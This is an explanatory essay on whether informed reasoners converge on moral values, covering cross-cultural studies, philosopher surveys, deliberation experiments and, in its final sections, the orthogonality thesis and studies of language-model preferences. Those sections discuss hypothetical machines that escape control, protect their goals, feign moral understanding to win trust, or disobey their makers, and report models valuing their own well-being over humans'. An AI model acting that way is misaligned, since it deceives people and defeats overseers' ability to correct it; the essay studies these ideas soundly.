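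Michele Moody-Adams, an American philosopher, objects that the meaning of what people do and say depends on their culture, so we can't be certain that the Hopi and their critics were judging the same thing. The encyclopedia replies that if this problem were as serious as she thinks, it would be just as hard to show that two cultures agree. That is fair, but it doesn't establish Brandt's conclusion, because he could rule out only the explanations he thought of, and he was comparing attitudes that people already had. Many of the Americans who would have pitied the birds presumably hunted or ate chicken. If both groups had tried to make their views about animals consistent, either might have changed its mind.

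### Insults in the American South

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich use the example of white northerners and white southerners in the United States, who share a language and much of their history. If even these two groups would go on disagreeing under ideal conditions, agreement between more distant groups seems unlikely.

The evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that the American South has a *culture of honour*, in which a man who lets an insult pass looks weak enough to rob. They trace it to settlers from the edges of Britain who lived by herding. Cattle are much easier to steal than land, and where the law was far away, a reputation for violence protected a man's herd.

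In surveys that Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues summarise in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, southern white men were no more likely than others to endorse general statements in favour of violence, such as the claim that many people learn only through violence. But they were more likely to approve of a man who punched a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife, and to say that someone who failed to fight over an insult was "not much of a man".

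In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In another, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike.

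Cohen and colleagues also ran three laboratory experiments at the University of Michigan, the first with 83 white male students, about half of them southerners. As a student walked down a corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and swore at him. In one experiment, testosterone rose by 12 per cent in insulted southerners and 6 per cent in insulted northerners, compared with 4 per cent in students who had not been insulted. In another, a large man then walked straight towards the student down a narrow hallway. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. Northerners stepped aside at about five feet whether or not they had been insulted.

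Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critique of how a textbook presents this research, argues that only the hallway result is statistically clear. The difference in visible anger was not significant, the hormone results were barely significant, and some of the regional differences in the letter study were not significant either. The blogger knew of no attempt to repeat the experiments. These weaknesses are serious, but the laboratory results matter least here because stepping aside late is not a moral opinion. The surveys and the letters are better evidence of what people think is right.

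Doris and his co-authors argue that the usual explanations of moral disagreement don't fit this case. Northerners and southerners both know what counts as an insult. Southerners don't seem to be making exceptions for themselves, because the employers had nothing to gain by sympathising with a stranger from Michigan. There is also no independent sign that southerners reason badly. Doris and his co-authors grant that southerners who vividly understood how many deaths the code causes might give it up, but those southerners might instead say that honour is worth the deaths.

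Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence. An employer can think the applicant did something terrible and still want to give him a second chance. This is a good reply to the letter study, but it fits the survey answers less well, because white southerners were more likely to call a violent response to an insult "extremely justified".

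Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, raises a more general objection. He uses a model of moral judgment that Stich helped develop, in which children absorb the norms around them without noticing and later apply them quickly, without conscious reasoning. This would explain why people often insist that something, such as consensual sex between siblings, is wrong but can't say why. If the model is right, most survey answers reflect what people picked up from those around them. Such answers are only a starting point for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit, so they don't show what people would think after using it.

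Fitzpatrick makes the same objection to an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, who gave American and Chinese students a story about a murder in a town. The authorities framed an innocent man because a riot would have killed many people unless someone was punished at once. The American students tended to say that this was wrong and the Chinese students that it was right, although both groups gave similar answers to factual questions about who would suffer. Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students also blamed the townspeople for what happened to the man, which suggests that they cared about his freedom too. Perhaps both groups value individual freedom and social harmony but weigh them differently. That would still be a disagreement like the one between the two ministers about the epidemic, and it is enough to lead the groups to different choices.

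Fitzpatrick is right that people who haven't reflected can't show us where reflection leads. But his defence makes the prediction of agreement very hard to test because, as he says, the prediction is compatible with any amount of disagreement among people who haven't used the right method. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* raises another problem for realists who use this defence. If reflective equilibrium leads people to agree only under idealised conditions, it doesn't explain how actual people could use it to discover moral facts.

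### Accidents and omissions

Fraser and Hauser see a better example of deep disagreement in Abarbanell and Hauser's *Mayan morality* (2010), a study of rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Most groups that psychologists have tested think it worse to cause harm by acting than to let the same harm happen, but the rural Maya did not. Follow-up questions suggested that they understood the stories and the rating scale, and saw the difference between causing harm and allowing it. They did share the common tendency to judge harming someone as a means to an end differently from harming them as a side effect.

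A better-educated and less rural group of Maya judged acts to be worse than omissions, as people in large societies usually do, but a group with less schooling did not. Psychologists call this tendency "omission bias", and many utilitarians think it is a mistake. So even if education brought people's values closer together here, it may have done so by spreading a mistake.

In a larger study published in 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to judge characters in short stories. In one story, a man took somebody else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looked like his own. In another, a man put insecticide in a water supply, either knowing it was poisonous or believing it was safe. Westerners thought a reasonable mistake excused the act almost completely, but most of the other groups did not. In some places,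 people judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake to be nearly or exactly as bad as one who did it knowingly.

Barrett has since argued against concluding from these results that some societies ignore what people intend. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that every society in the study accepted some excuses for hitting a man, such as self-defence. The importance of intention varied no more between societies than between kinds of offence. Differences in how each society judged particular offences accounted for about twice as much of the variation.

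Historical records show something similar. In a search of anthropologists' reports discussed by Barrett and Saxe, 16 of the 38 societies with enough information had at least one rule that imposed the same penalty for accidental and deliberate harm. But these rules mostly concerned killing and were often meant to compensate the victim's family.

Many people in Madagascar believe that incest makes crops fail and children die, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understood the importance of intention. If someone broke a neighbour's bucket by accident, an apology and a replacement were enough, but breaking it on purpose could lead to a village assembly and further penalties. Astuti and Bloch think that people faced with incest consider both who is to blame and what the act threatens to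 do to society.

Facts might remove the moral difference in the Malagasy example, since people who stopped believing that incest destroys crops would have less reason to punish a couple who acted in ignorance. The other differences are harder to classify. People from societies with strong kinship ties tended to excuse mistakes less, perhaps because a harmed family there can get compensation only from whoever did the harm. If so, Westerners in the same position might adopt the same rule.

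Researchers who look for agreement between cultures find that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) mentions rules against lying, stealing and killing in many otherwise different societies, and versions of the Golden Rule in Confucian and Buddhist texts. Some philosophers infer that all societies share a minimal morality. This agreement is thin, in Sobel's sense. Nearly everyone condemns killing in general, but people in the studies in Chiapas and elsewhere disagreed about what makes one killing worse than another.

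### What philosophers think

Unlike these participants, moral philosophers have spent years examining their moral views. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question asked about three approaches to ethics: consequentialism; deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results; and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could favour more than one.

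| Question | Answers philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| What is the right approach to ethics? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |

Philosophers are divided almost evenly about the theory of right and wrong, but they agree much more about some particular issues. They are split on others, such as eating meat, which nearly half accepted, while most of the rest favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

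It is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from reasoning. Philosophers in English-speaking universities tend to be secular and on the political left, and people with those views usually oppose capital punishment whether or not they have studied ethics. In the first version of the survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 56 per cent of 931 philosophers favoured moral realism. The figure rose to 62 per cent in the later survey, but that survey covered a wider population, so the rise needn't mean that anyone was persuaded.

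The American philosopher Brian Leiter thinks disagreement among philosophers is much better evidence against moral realism than anything anthropologists have found. Moral philosophers are better placed to reflect than almost anyone, yet after more than two thousand years they still disagree about the foundations of their subject. Leiter, following Nietzsche, thinks this is because there are no moral facts to discover. In his view, philosophers can build a respectable argument for almost any moral outlook, and which one convinces a reader depends on that reader's psychological needs.

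Experts in other subjects agree more than moral philosophers do. Prabhpal Singh notes that people often take agreement among experts as a sign that a discipline's methods are reliable, and would be puzzled if experts in a subject that discovers objective truths permanently disagreed. A commenter on Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports (2015), compares moral philosophy with mathematics, where experts agree about a vast body of results. The commenter could think of only one moral claim that all moral philosophers accept, which is that it is wrong to make an innocent person suffer purely for one's own pleasure.

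One reply is that philosophers are further from ideal than Leiter supposes. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers pairs of cases like the runaway tram, and found that their verdicts depended on which case came first. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for other people, and a later experiment found it even when philosophers with relevant expertise were told to reflect. A doctorate in ethics would apparently not have removed Nina's trouble with the tram and the doctor. This helps a defender of convergence, because the survey then doesn't show what flawless reasoners would think, but it also weakens the hope that study and reflection remove such errors.

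The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement adds that philosophers describe the right method of reflection so vaguely that it is hard to say whether anyone has ever used it properly. The Notre Dame dissertation that criticises Fitzpatrick also rejects Leiter's explanation, and argues that philosophers disagree because they have different evidence. Since they read the same books, their evidence may well differ in how particular cases strike them. A philosopher who finds it obvious that nobody may kill one patient to save five can tell a colleague so, but that won't make it obvious to him. If this kind of evidence divides them, sharing all their information might not lead them to agree.

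Sampson argues in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that sceptical appeals to moral disagreement undermine themselves. Some sceptics say that when equally competent people disagree about a claim, everyone should suspend judgment about it. But equally competent philosophers disagree about that rule, so anyone who follows it should suspend judgment about the rule itself. Sampson thinks other arguments from disagreement have the same flaw, because they all depend on philosophical premises as controversial as the moral views they are used against.

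If Sampson is right, disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that there are no moral truths. But it still counts against the prediction that careful thought leads people to agree, because that prediction is about what people would come to believe, not about whether they should suspend judgment along the way.

### Do clever people agree more?

Psychologists have compared people's moral views with their scores on reasoning tests. Many use *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2025, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates reported two studies of about 1,300 British adults in total. People with higher scores tended to give somewhat less weight to every type of moral concern.

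This shows that ability and moral outlook are related, but not that able people agree more. A group can have a lower average rating whether its members agree more or less. If three people with low ability scores rate the importance of loyalty at 3, 4 and 5, and three with high scores rate it at 1, 3 and 5, the high scorers have a lower average (3 rather than 4) but disagree more. To test whether able people agree more, researchers would have to compare the spread of answers at each level of ability. The results may also partly reflect differences in how readily people call everything important on a questionnaire.

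Dan Kahan and colleagues measured disagreement more directly, although about facts. In 2013 they reported an experiment with 1,111 American adults, some of whom saw these invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The people who didn't use the cream did better: 107 out of 128 improved (84 per cent), compared with 223 out of 298 (75 per cent) of those who used it. The cream can seem to work because 223 is by far the largest number. As one would expect, participants who were good with numbers were more likely to see that people did better without it.

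Other participants saw the same numbers, labelled as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among those who were bad with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan concluded that people who are good with numbers use that ability selectively, checking the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer.

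If that were generally true, better reasoning could drive people apart even about matters of fact. But later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Emil Persson and colleagues published a replication in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea on a large representative sample of Americans in 2023. Neither team found good evidence that politics distorts numerate people's judgments more than other people's. This removes one reason to think that intelligence increases disagreement, but it doesn't show that intelligence reduces it. People who read a table about handguns correctly can still disagree about values, because some may care more about the right to carry a handgun than about the crime rate.

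### Talking it over

Deliberation experiments come closer to testing what information and discussion do, because they measure the same people's opinions before and afterwards. In 2019, James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought together about 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the American electorate, near Dallas for a long weekend. The voters received balanced briefings, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts. At the start, about 80 per cent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally. By the end, about 40 per cent did. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60 per cent to about 20. The parties ended up closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most sharply.

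The main objection here is that the questions were about policies. A Republican who learned what it would cost to remove millions of people could have dropped the idea without changing any final value, just as Karl would have voted for the bridge if the survey had found little risk to the frogs. The organisers also chose the briefings and experts. They tried to be fair, but different choices might have changed people's opinions in other ways.

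The effect of discussion also depends on who takes part. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie invited about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, in Colorado, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. After talking, members of the same group agreed more, even when they gave their opinions privately, but participants from the two cities were further apart than before. The groups had no briefings or experts, so the study is better evidence about discussion than about knowledge. The agreement within groups seems to have come largely from something other than reasoning, since the same kind of discussion pushed people in the two cities in opposite directions.

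### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than a hundred countries about subjects such as religion, divorce and bringing up children. Political scientists such as Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have used the results to argue that as people become richer and more secure, they care less about obedience and more about personal freedom. Most countries have become richer, so many readers expect them all to end up with similar values.

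The survey asked the same 40 questions about values in each of its seven rounds. More than 400,000 people answered in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Between 1981 and 2022, these countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the questions. The gaps widened most on questions about personal freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on whether euthanasia is.

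Canada and Hong Kong show how the same answers can look like convergence and divergence. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always justifiable, these were the average opinions of homosexuality:

| | Around 2000 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Average of the two | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Gap between them | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Both places became more accepting, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew by half. Someone who looks only at the direction of change will miss this and conclude that they are heading for the same view. Income doesn't explain the wider gap, because income per person roughly doubled in both places.

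A growing gap could be temporary. Suppose two countries both move steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 40 years, but one starts 20 years after the other. The gap grows from nothing to 0.3 in the first 20 years, stays there for the next 20, and then shrinks to nothing. In the surveys, most of the divergence came before the late 2000s, and 33 countries that took part in each decade were no more divided in the 2010s than in the 2000s. We would expect this pattern in the middle of such a process, but also if the countries had settled into lasting differences.

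Some countries' values have moved in opposite directions. When the survey first reached Australia, 39 per cent of people there listed obedience among the important qualities for a child to learn, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan. In the latest results, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. But neighbouring countries have become more alike, and so have countries with similar religions when compared with the rest. Geographic closeness now predicts shared values about twice as well as it did in the first round.

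The 40 questions cover only some of what people value. Only 11 countries could be compared in the first round, compared with more than 50 in recent rounds, but the divergence also appears among countries that took part repeatedly. The figures are also national averages, so they don't show disagreement within countries, which has grown in some and fallen in others. In the United States, voters' positions on political issues moved further apart between 1988 and 2024, while the share of adults with university degrees rose considerably.

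People have far more information than they did in 1981, and most countries have more schooling. If information and education were enough to make values converge, we should see some sign of it in the surveys. But people can have access to information without using it to examine their values, and a country's average can change because of migration, politics or the deaths of older people, even if nobody has reasoned about their values.

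### From better informed to fully informed

Predicting what people would think under ideal conditions means extending a trend far beyond the people anyone has studied, and even a clear trend could mislead us. Each round of briefings might bring two groups closer by resolving some of their factual disagreements. But if the groups also had different final values, they would never fully agree, like the two people whose reflection led to different endpoints.

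It is just as hard to predict whether a disagreement that has lasted for centuries will continue. Utilitarians and Kantians may never agree, or it may be that nobody has yet thought of the argument that would persuade one side.

A better experiment would first check that people agreed about the facts, then give them time and help to reflect, and then ask what they wanted for its own sake. Brandt and Peng's team asked about the facts but didn't ask anyone to reconsider. The voters in Texas mostly reconsidered which policies would work.

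Even if such an experiment led everyone to agree, the participants would all be human, and their agreement might depend on something in human brains or upbringing that Caligula lacks. Disagreement would be easier to interpret, because if two people had the relevant facts, reasoned as well as anyone can and still wanted different things, the convergence claim would be doubtful even for humans.

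## Would a highly intelligent artificial agent come to share human values?

An artificial agent might not have a human brain or a human childhood. Philosophers have argued about whether great intelligence would still lead it to human values, and researchers have begun to measure what existing AI systems seem to prefer.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His examples include machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

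Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the thesis more modest than it may sound, because some philosophers expect more than this of a rational agent. The thesis requires only that someone like Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, could be very clever at planning to suffer on those days. Bostrom takes no side on whether such a man is irrational.

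The thesis is easy to defend if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, since nothing a machine learned could then give it a new final goal by itself. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming them.

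He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to store a complicated goal, and a machine that had an urgent goal of becoming stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

### From ideal agents to machines people could build

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes a machine twenty years to look up.

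Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that receives a numerical reward and chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. The reward can be given for anything, so the same design could pursue paperclips or the happiness of whales. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But Armstrong imagines giving a similar agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have paperclips as its final goal has to say that even this designer would fail, and that a determined human society would fail even with a million years to try.

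Next he considers machines about as capable as a person. If people could build one, he thinks they could give it the goals of any human who has ever lived, from saints to serial killers, if necessary by copying a brain. He argues that the range of possible goals is wider still, because people pursue many more things as means than as ends. A man with a gun to his head, for example, may work ingeniously at whatever the gunman wants. If a programmer put a gunman and a hostage into one program, the whole program would pursue the gunman's goal. The gunman part could be quite stupid, since it would only have to measure progress and punish failure.

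Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for machines far more intelligent than any human. The process used to create them, perhaps letting machines improve themselves, might change their goals. One of his replies involves an *oracle*, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an ordinary machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary machine asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that produces the most paperclips. Together they behave like a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies that this could happen has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop working when a machine with such a goal asked it a question.

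The argument from AIXI is unlikely to persuade a moral realist. AIXI's reward comes from outside, and its reasoning never evaluates whether that reward is worth pursuing, so the argument assumes that intelligence can't correct a final goal. The oracle argument is stronger because it doesn't assume this about the oracle. Even if the oracle could know every moral truth, the paperclip machine would never query it about them.

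### Possible and likely

A car without brakes is possible, but this doesn't tell us how many cars lack them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that people often confuse three claims about intelligent machines:

- a machine with goals hostile to humans is possible,
- there is a substantial chance that people will build one, and
- intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a machine's goals will almost certainly be hostile.

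Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility. The post attributes some of the confusion to their wording. For example, Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which could suggest that every goal is about equally likely.

The post also gives reasons why intelligent machines might tend to have goals that suit humans. Nearly all developers want their machines not to destroy the world. The easiest way to build an intelligent machine may be to copy human brains or imitate evolution. And a machine may be unable to understand social behaviour without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. But Bostrom remarks that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which is also a claim about what is likely.

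Even if these reasons are good, most of them don't support the convergence claim. If developers manage to build a kind machine, it shares our values because they made it that way, and a more intelligent machine from a careless developer might not share them. Only the suggestion about social understanding implies that becoming more intelligent would itself change what the machine wants.

For people deciding how to build highly intelligent machines, the most important question is how likely the machines are to share human values. But the broadest convergence claim, that all fully informed agents who reason soundly would share the same values, would be false if even one such agent could care only about making paperclips. Whether such an agent is possible depends partly on what we count as intelligence.

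### Two kinds of intelligence

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises: machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises but think they are true of different kinds of intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow. They take the orthogonality thesis to be about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. But a machine that could escape our control, they say, would need *general* intelligence like ours, which lets people reflect on their goals and change them.

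Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. In stories about dangerous AI, a machine built to play chess or Go works out that it should seize power supplies or kill anyone who might switch it off. Such a machine is thinking like the general, because it considers much more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

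*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) replies that the machine could consider this thought without concluding that it was true, just as more intelligence doesn't make an agent more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so by that standard it should keep its goal. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to protect their final goals for the same reason.

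Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The paperclip maker changes its final goal because this leads to more paperclips. The two machines then share a value, but only through arational convergence, since one gave in to a threat.

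The example of the general supports Häggström more than it supports Müller and Cannon. She gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has changed only her means. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but that adult presumably cared about the child before the game began.

They are more convincing when they say that people sometimes change their final goals after reflecting. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want. That explanation seems inadequate, because a person can have several conflicting final values and revise one in light of the others without being confused. A machine with several conflicting goals could do the same, though one with a single precise goal couldn't. The result might depend on the order in which the machine considered its goals, as it did for Nina with the tram and the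 doctor.

Häggström also admits that part of his case is circular. A biologist asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems mattered more. He answered that a machine that gave up paperclips for this reason would never have had them as its final goal. His answer assumes that agents can have final goals that no discovery would change, which some realists deny.

### What the realist has to show

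Their argument is as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth wanting.
2. An agent that discovered what is worth wanting would want it.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would want what is worth wanting.

A realist can add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves very little. We can also imagine a machine that is brilliant at everything else but thinks the earth is flat, though we don't expect one to exist. If a machine could master every other subject, it would be strange for it to get only ethics wrong.

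Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A correct proof gives the same result whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance humans and machines would agree about them.

But a proof only shows what follows from its axioms. A machine could follow every step from "suffering is bad" to "we should close this farm" and still ask why it should accept that suffering is bad. Evidence would correct a machine that thought the earth was flat, because its rockets would miss their targets. It wouldn't correct mistaken moral beliefs in the same way, because a machine that held them could still predict everything correctly. The realist can reply that mathematicians also came to accept their axioms without testing them by experiment, and that seeing that agony is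 bad is no more mysterious. This is a fair defence of the possibility of moral knowledge, but it doesn't show that every intelligent agent would have it. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, might not need moral knowledge to do so.

Häggström says the realist needs three things to be true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that learning them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

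Even if a machine acted on the moral truth, it might not share human values. Häggström, following Bostrom, points out that if pleasure were the only good, a machine that acted on this would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Sekatskaya thinks that a machine that found a mistake in the values people gave it would have a duty to disobey them.

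### Can an agent know what is right and not care?

The claim that discovering what is right would motivate a machine to do it returns us to the dispute between internalists and externalists. David Brink, an externalist, defended the possibility of an *amoralist*, someone who knows what morality requires and is completely unmoved by it. Vera, for example, can explain correctly and in detail what she owes her elderly neighbour, but feels no inclination to do any of it. She may ask why she should care, and Brink thought philosophers should take this question seriously. If someone like Vera is possible, moral judgments don't necessarily motivate the people who make them.

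Some internalists say that Vera doesn't really judge that she ought to help, and that when she says "I ought to", she means only that most people would say she ought to. But an externalist can suppose that Vera thinks most people are wrong about what neighbours owe each other, and that she has worked out a better view of her own, which doesn't motivate her either. In that case, she can't mean only that most people would say she ought to help.

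In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defended internalism by comparing the amoralist to a man blind from birth who has a device that lets him feel differences in colour through his skin. The man uses the word "red" as reliably as sighted people do. Philosophers disagree about whether he has fully mastered the word, so his reliability alone can't settle the question. On Smith's view, Vera's reliable use of "ought" can't settle whether she is making moral judgments, either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Vera as a proof of externalism, but it doesn't prove internalism.

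Smith's argument for this relies on his objection that externalism gives good people a fetish about doing what is right, but externalists have a reasonable answer to it.

Smith's version of internalism is also weaker than the realist needs. A severely depressed man may know that he ought to visit his sick mother and feel no desire to go. To allow for such people, Smith said only that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. A machine could then know what was right and remain unmoved if it were practically irrational, and Bostrom would say it could still be extremely good at planning.

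A machine might be able to predict what the most careful moral philosophers would conclude about any case, and use this ability only to win people's trust so that it can make more paperclips. An externalist can say that the machine knows what is right but doesn't care. A strict internalist has to say that it makes no moral judgments at all. Both expect the same behavior from it.

Internalism therefore helps the realist less than it seems to. It implies that a machine hasn't discovered what is right unless the discovery motivates it. This makes the second premise true, but it also makes the first harder to satisfy. The realist would have to show that intelligence is enough to make a machine capable of being motivated in this way. Even then, the moral motive might be weak, and a machine with a stronger desire to make paperclips might act on that desire instead.

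Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine might lack moral motivation has to argue for this. They note that Kant expected more rational beings to have both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it. But the claim that the machine would have moral motivation needs an argument too. Sekatskaya accepts that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since free agents can choose to do wrong. She still expects a machine that is a genuine moral agent to do what is right because that is its duty, but people have duties too and often neglect them.

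### What language models choose

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to predict text written mostly by humans, and companies then trained them further to give helpful and inoffensive answers. They therefore did not develop independently of human influence, but researchers can still ask many models of different ability the same questions to check whether more capable models agree more.

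Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the outcomes, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

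They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The chance that a model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the model should choose outcome 1 about 73 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the recorded choices.

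This worked better for larger models, whose choices were more consistent. The largest ones had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each one's list of utilities as an arrow and calculated the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

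Mazeika and colleagues found that AI models that did better on a broad test of academic knowledge had more similar utilities, even when the models came from different families. They call this "utility convergence". To measure similarity, they treated each model's utilities as a vector and compared the vectors' directions. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 1, −1 and 0, their similarity is 0.5.

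They suggest this is because the models learned from much the same text. This seems plausible, and if it is true, the result is poor evidence that intelligence leads to shared values. Students who copy from the same book will produce more similar essays the more carefully they copy, whether or not the book is right.

There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that weaker models answer less consistently, which can hide agreement, as it does with wine judges. If the settled preferences of any two models correlate at 0.9, their measured utilities will correlate at only 0.45 when random error makes up half the variation, but at about 0.86 when it makes up 5 per cent. More capable models would then look more alike even if their preferences were no more similar. Asking the same question many times reduces this problem but may not remove it.

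The choices also mix final and instrumental values. A model's answer about property rights for AI systems may depend on what it predicts those rights would lead to. As models become better informed, their predictions should become more alike, and so should their choices, just as a good survey could bring Karl's vote into line with Ines's without changing what either wants. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models increasingly valued some states as means to others.

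Greater agreement also didn't bring the models to values most people would accept. The choices of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny ranking lives by nationality.

Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed. This fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, although the researchers saw no sign that the models resisted changes. When the researchers trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new questions. If training can change a model's values without making it less capable, that supports the orthogonality thesis, at least for this kind of machine.

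### Further from people, and divided by company

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that more capable models gave moral judgments further from people's, the opposite of what we would expect if they were converging on human values. Kirgis gave models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and asked them to rate how wrong each was, from 0 to 4. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same cases. One case, which tests loyalty, describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

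On average, the models judged unkindness, unfairness and bullying more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. For almost every company, the newer and more capable models were further from the American average. The models also differed from British adults with high scores on reasoning tests, who gave less weight to every type of moral concern.

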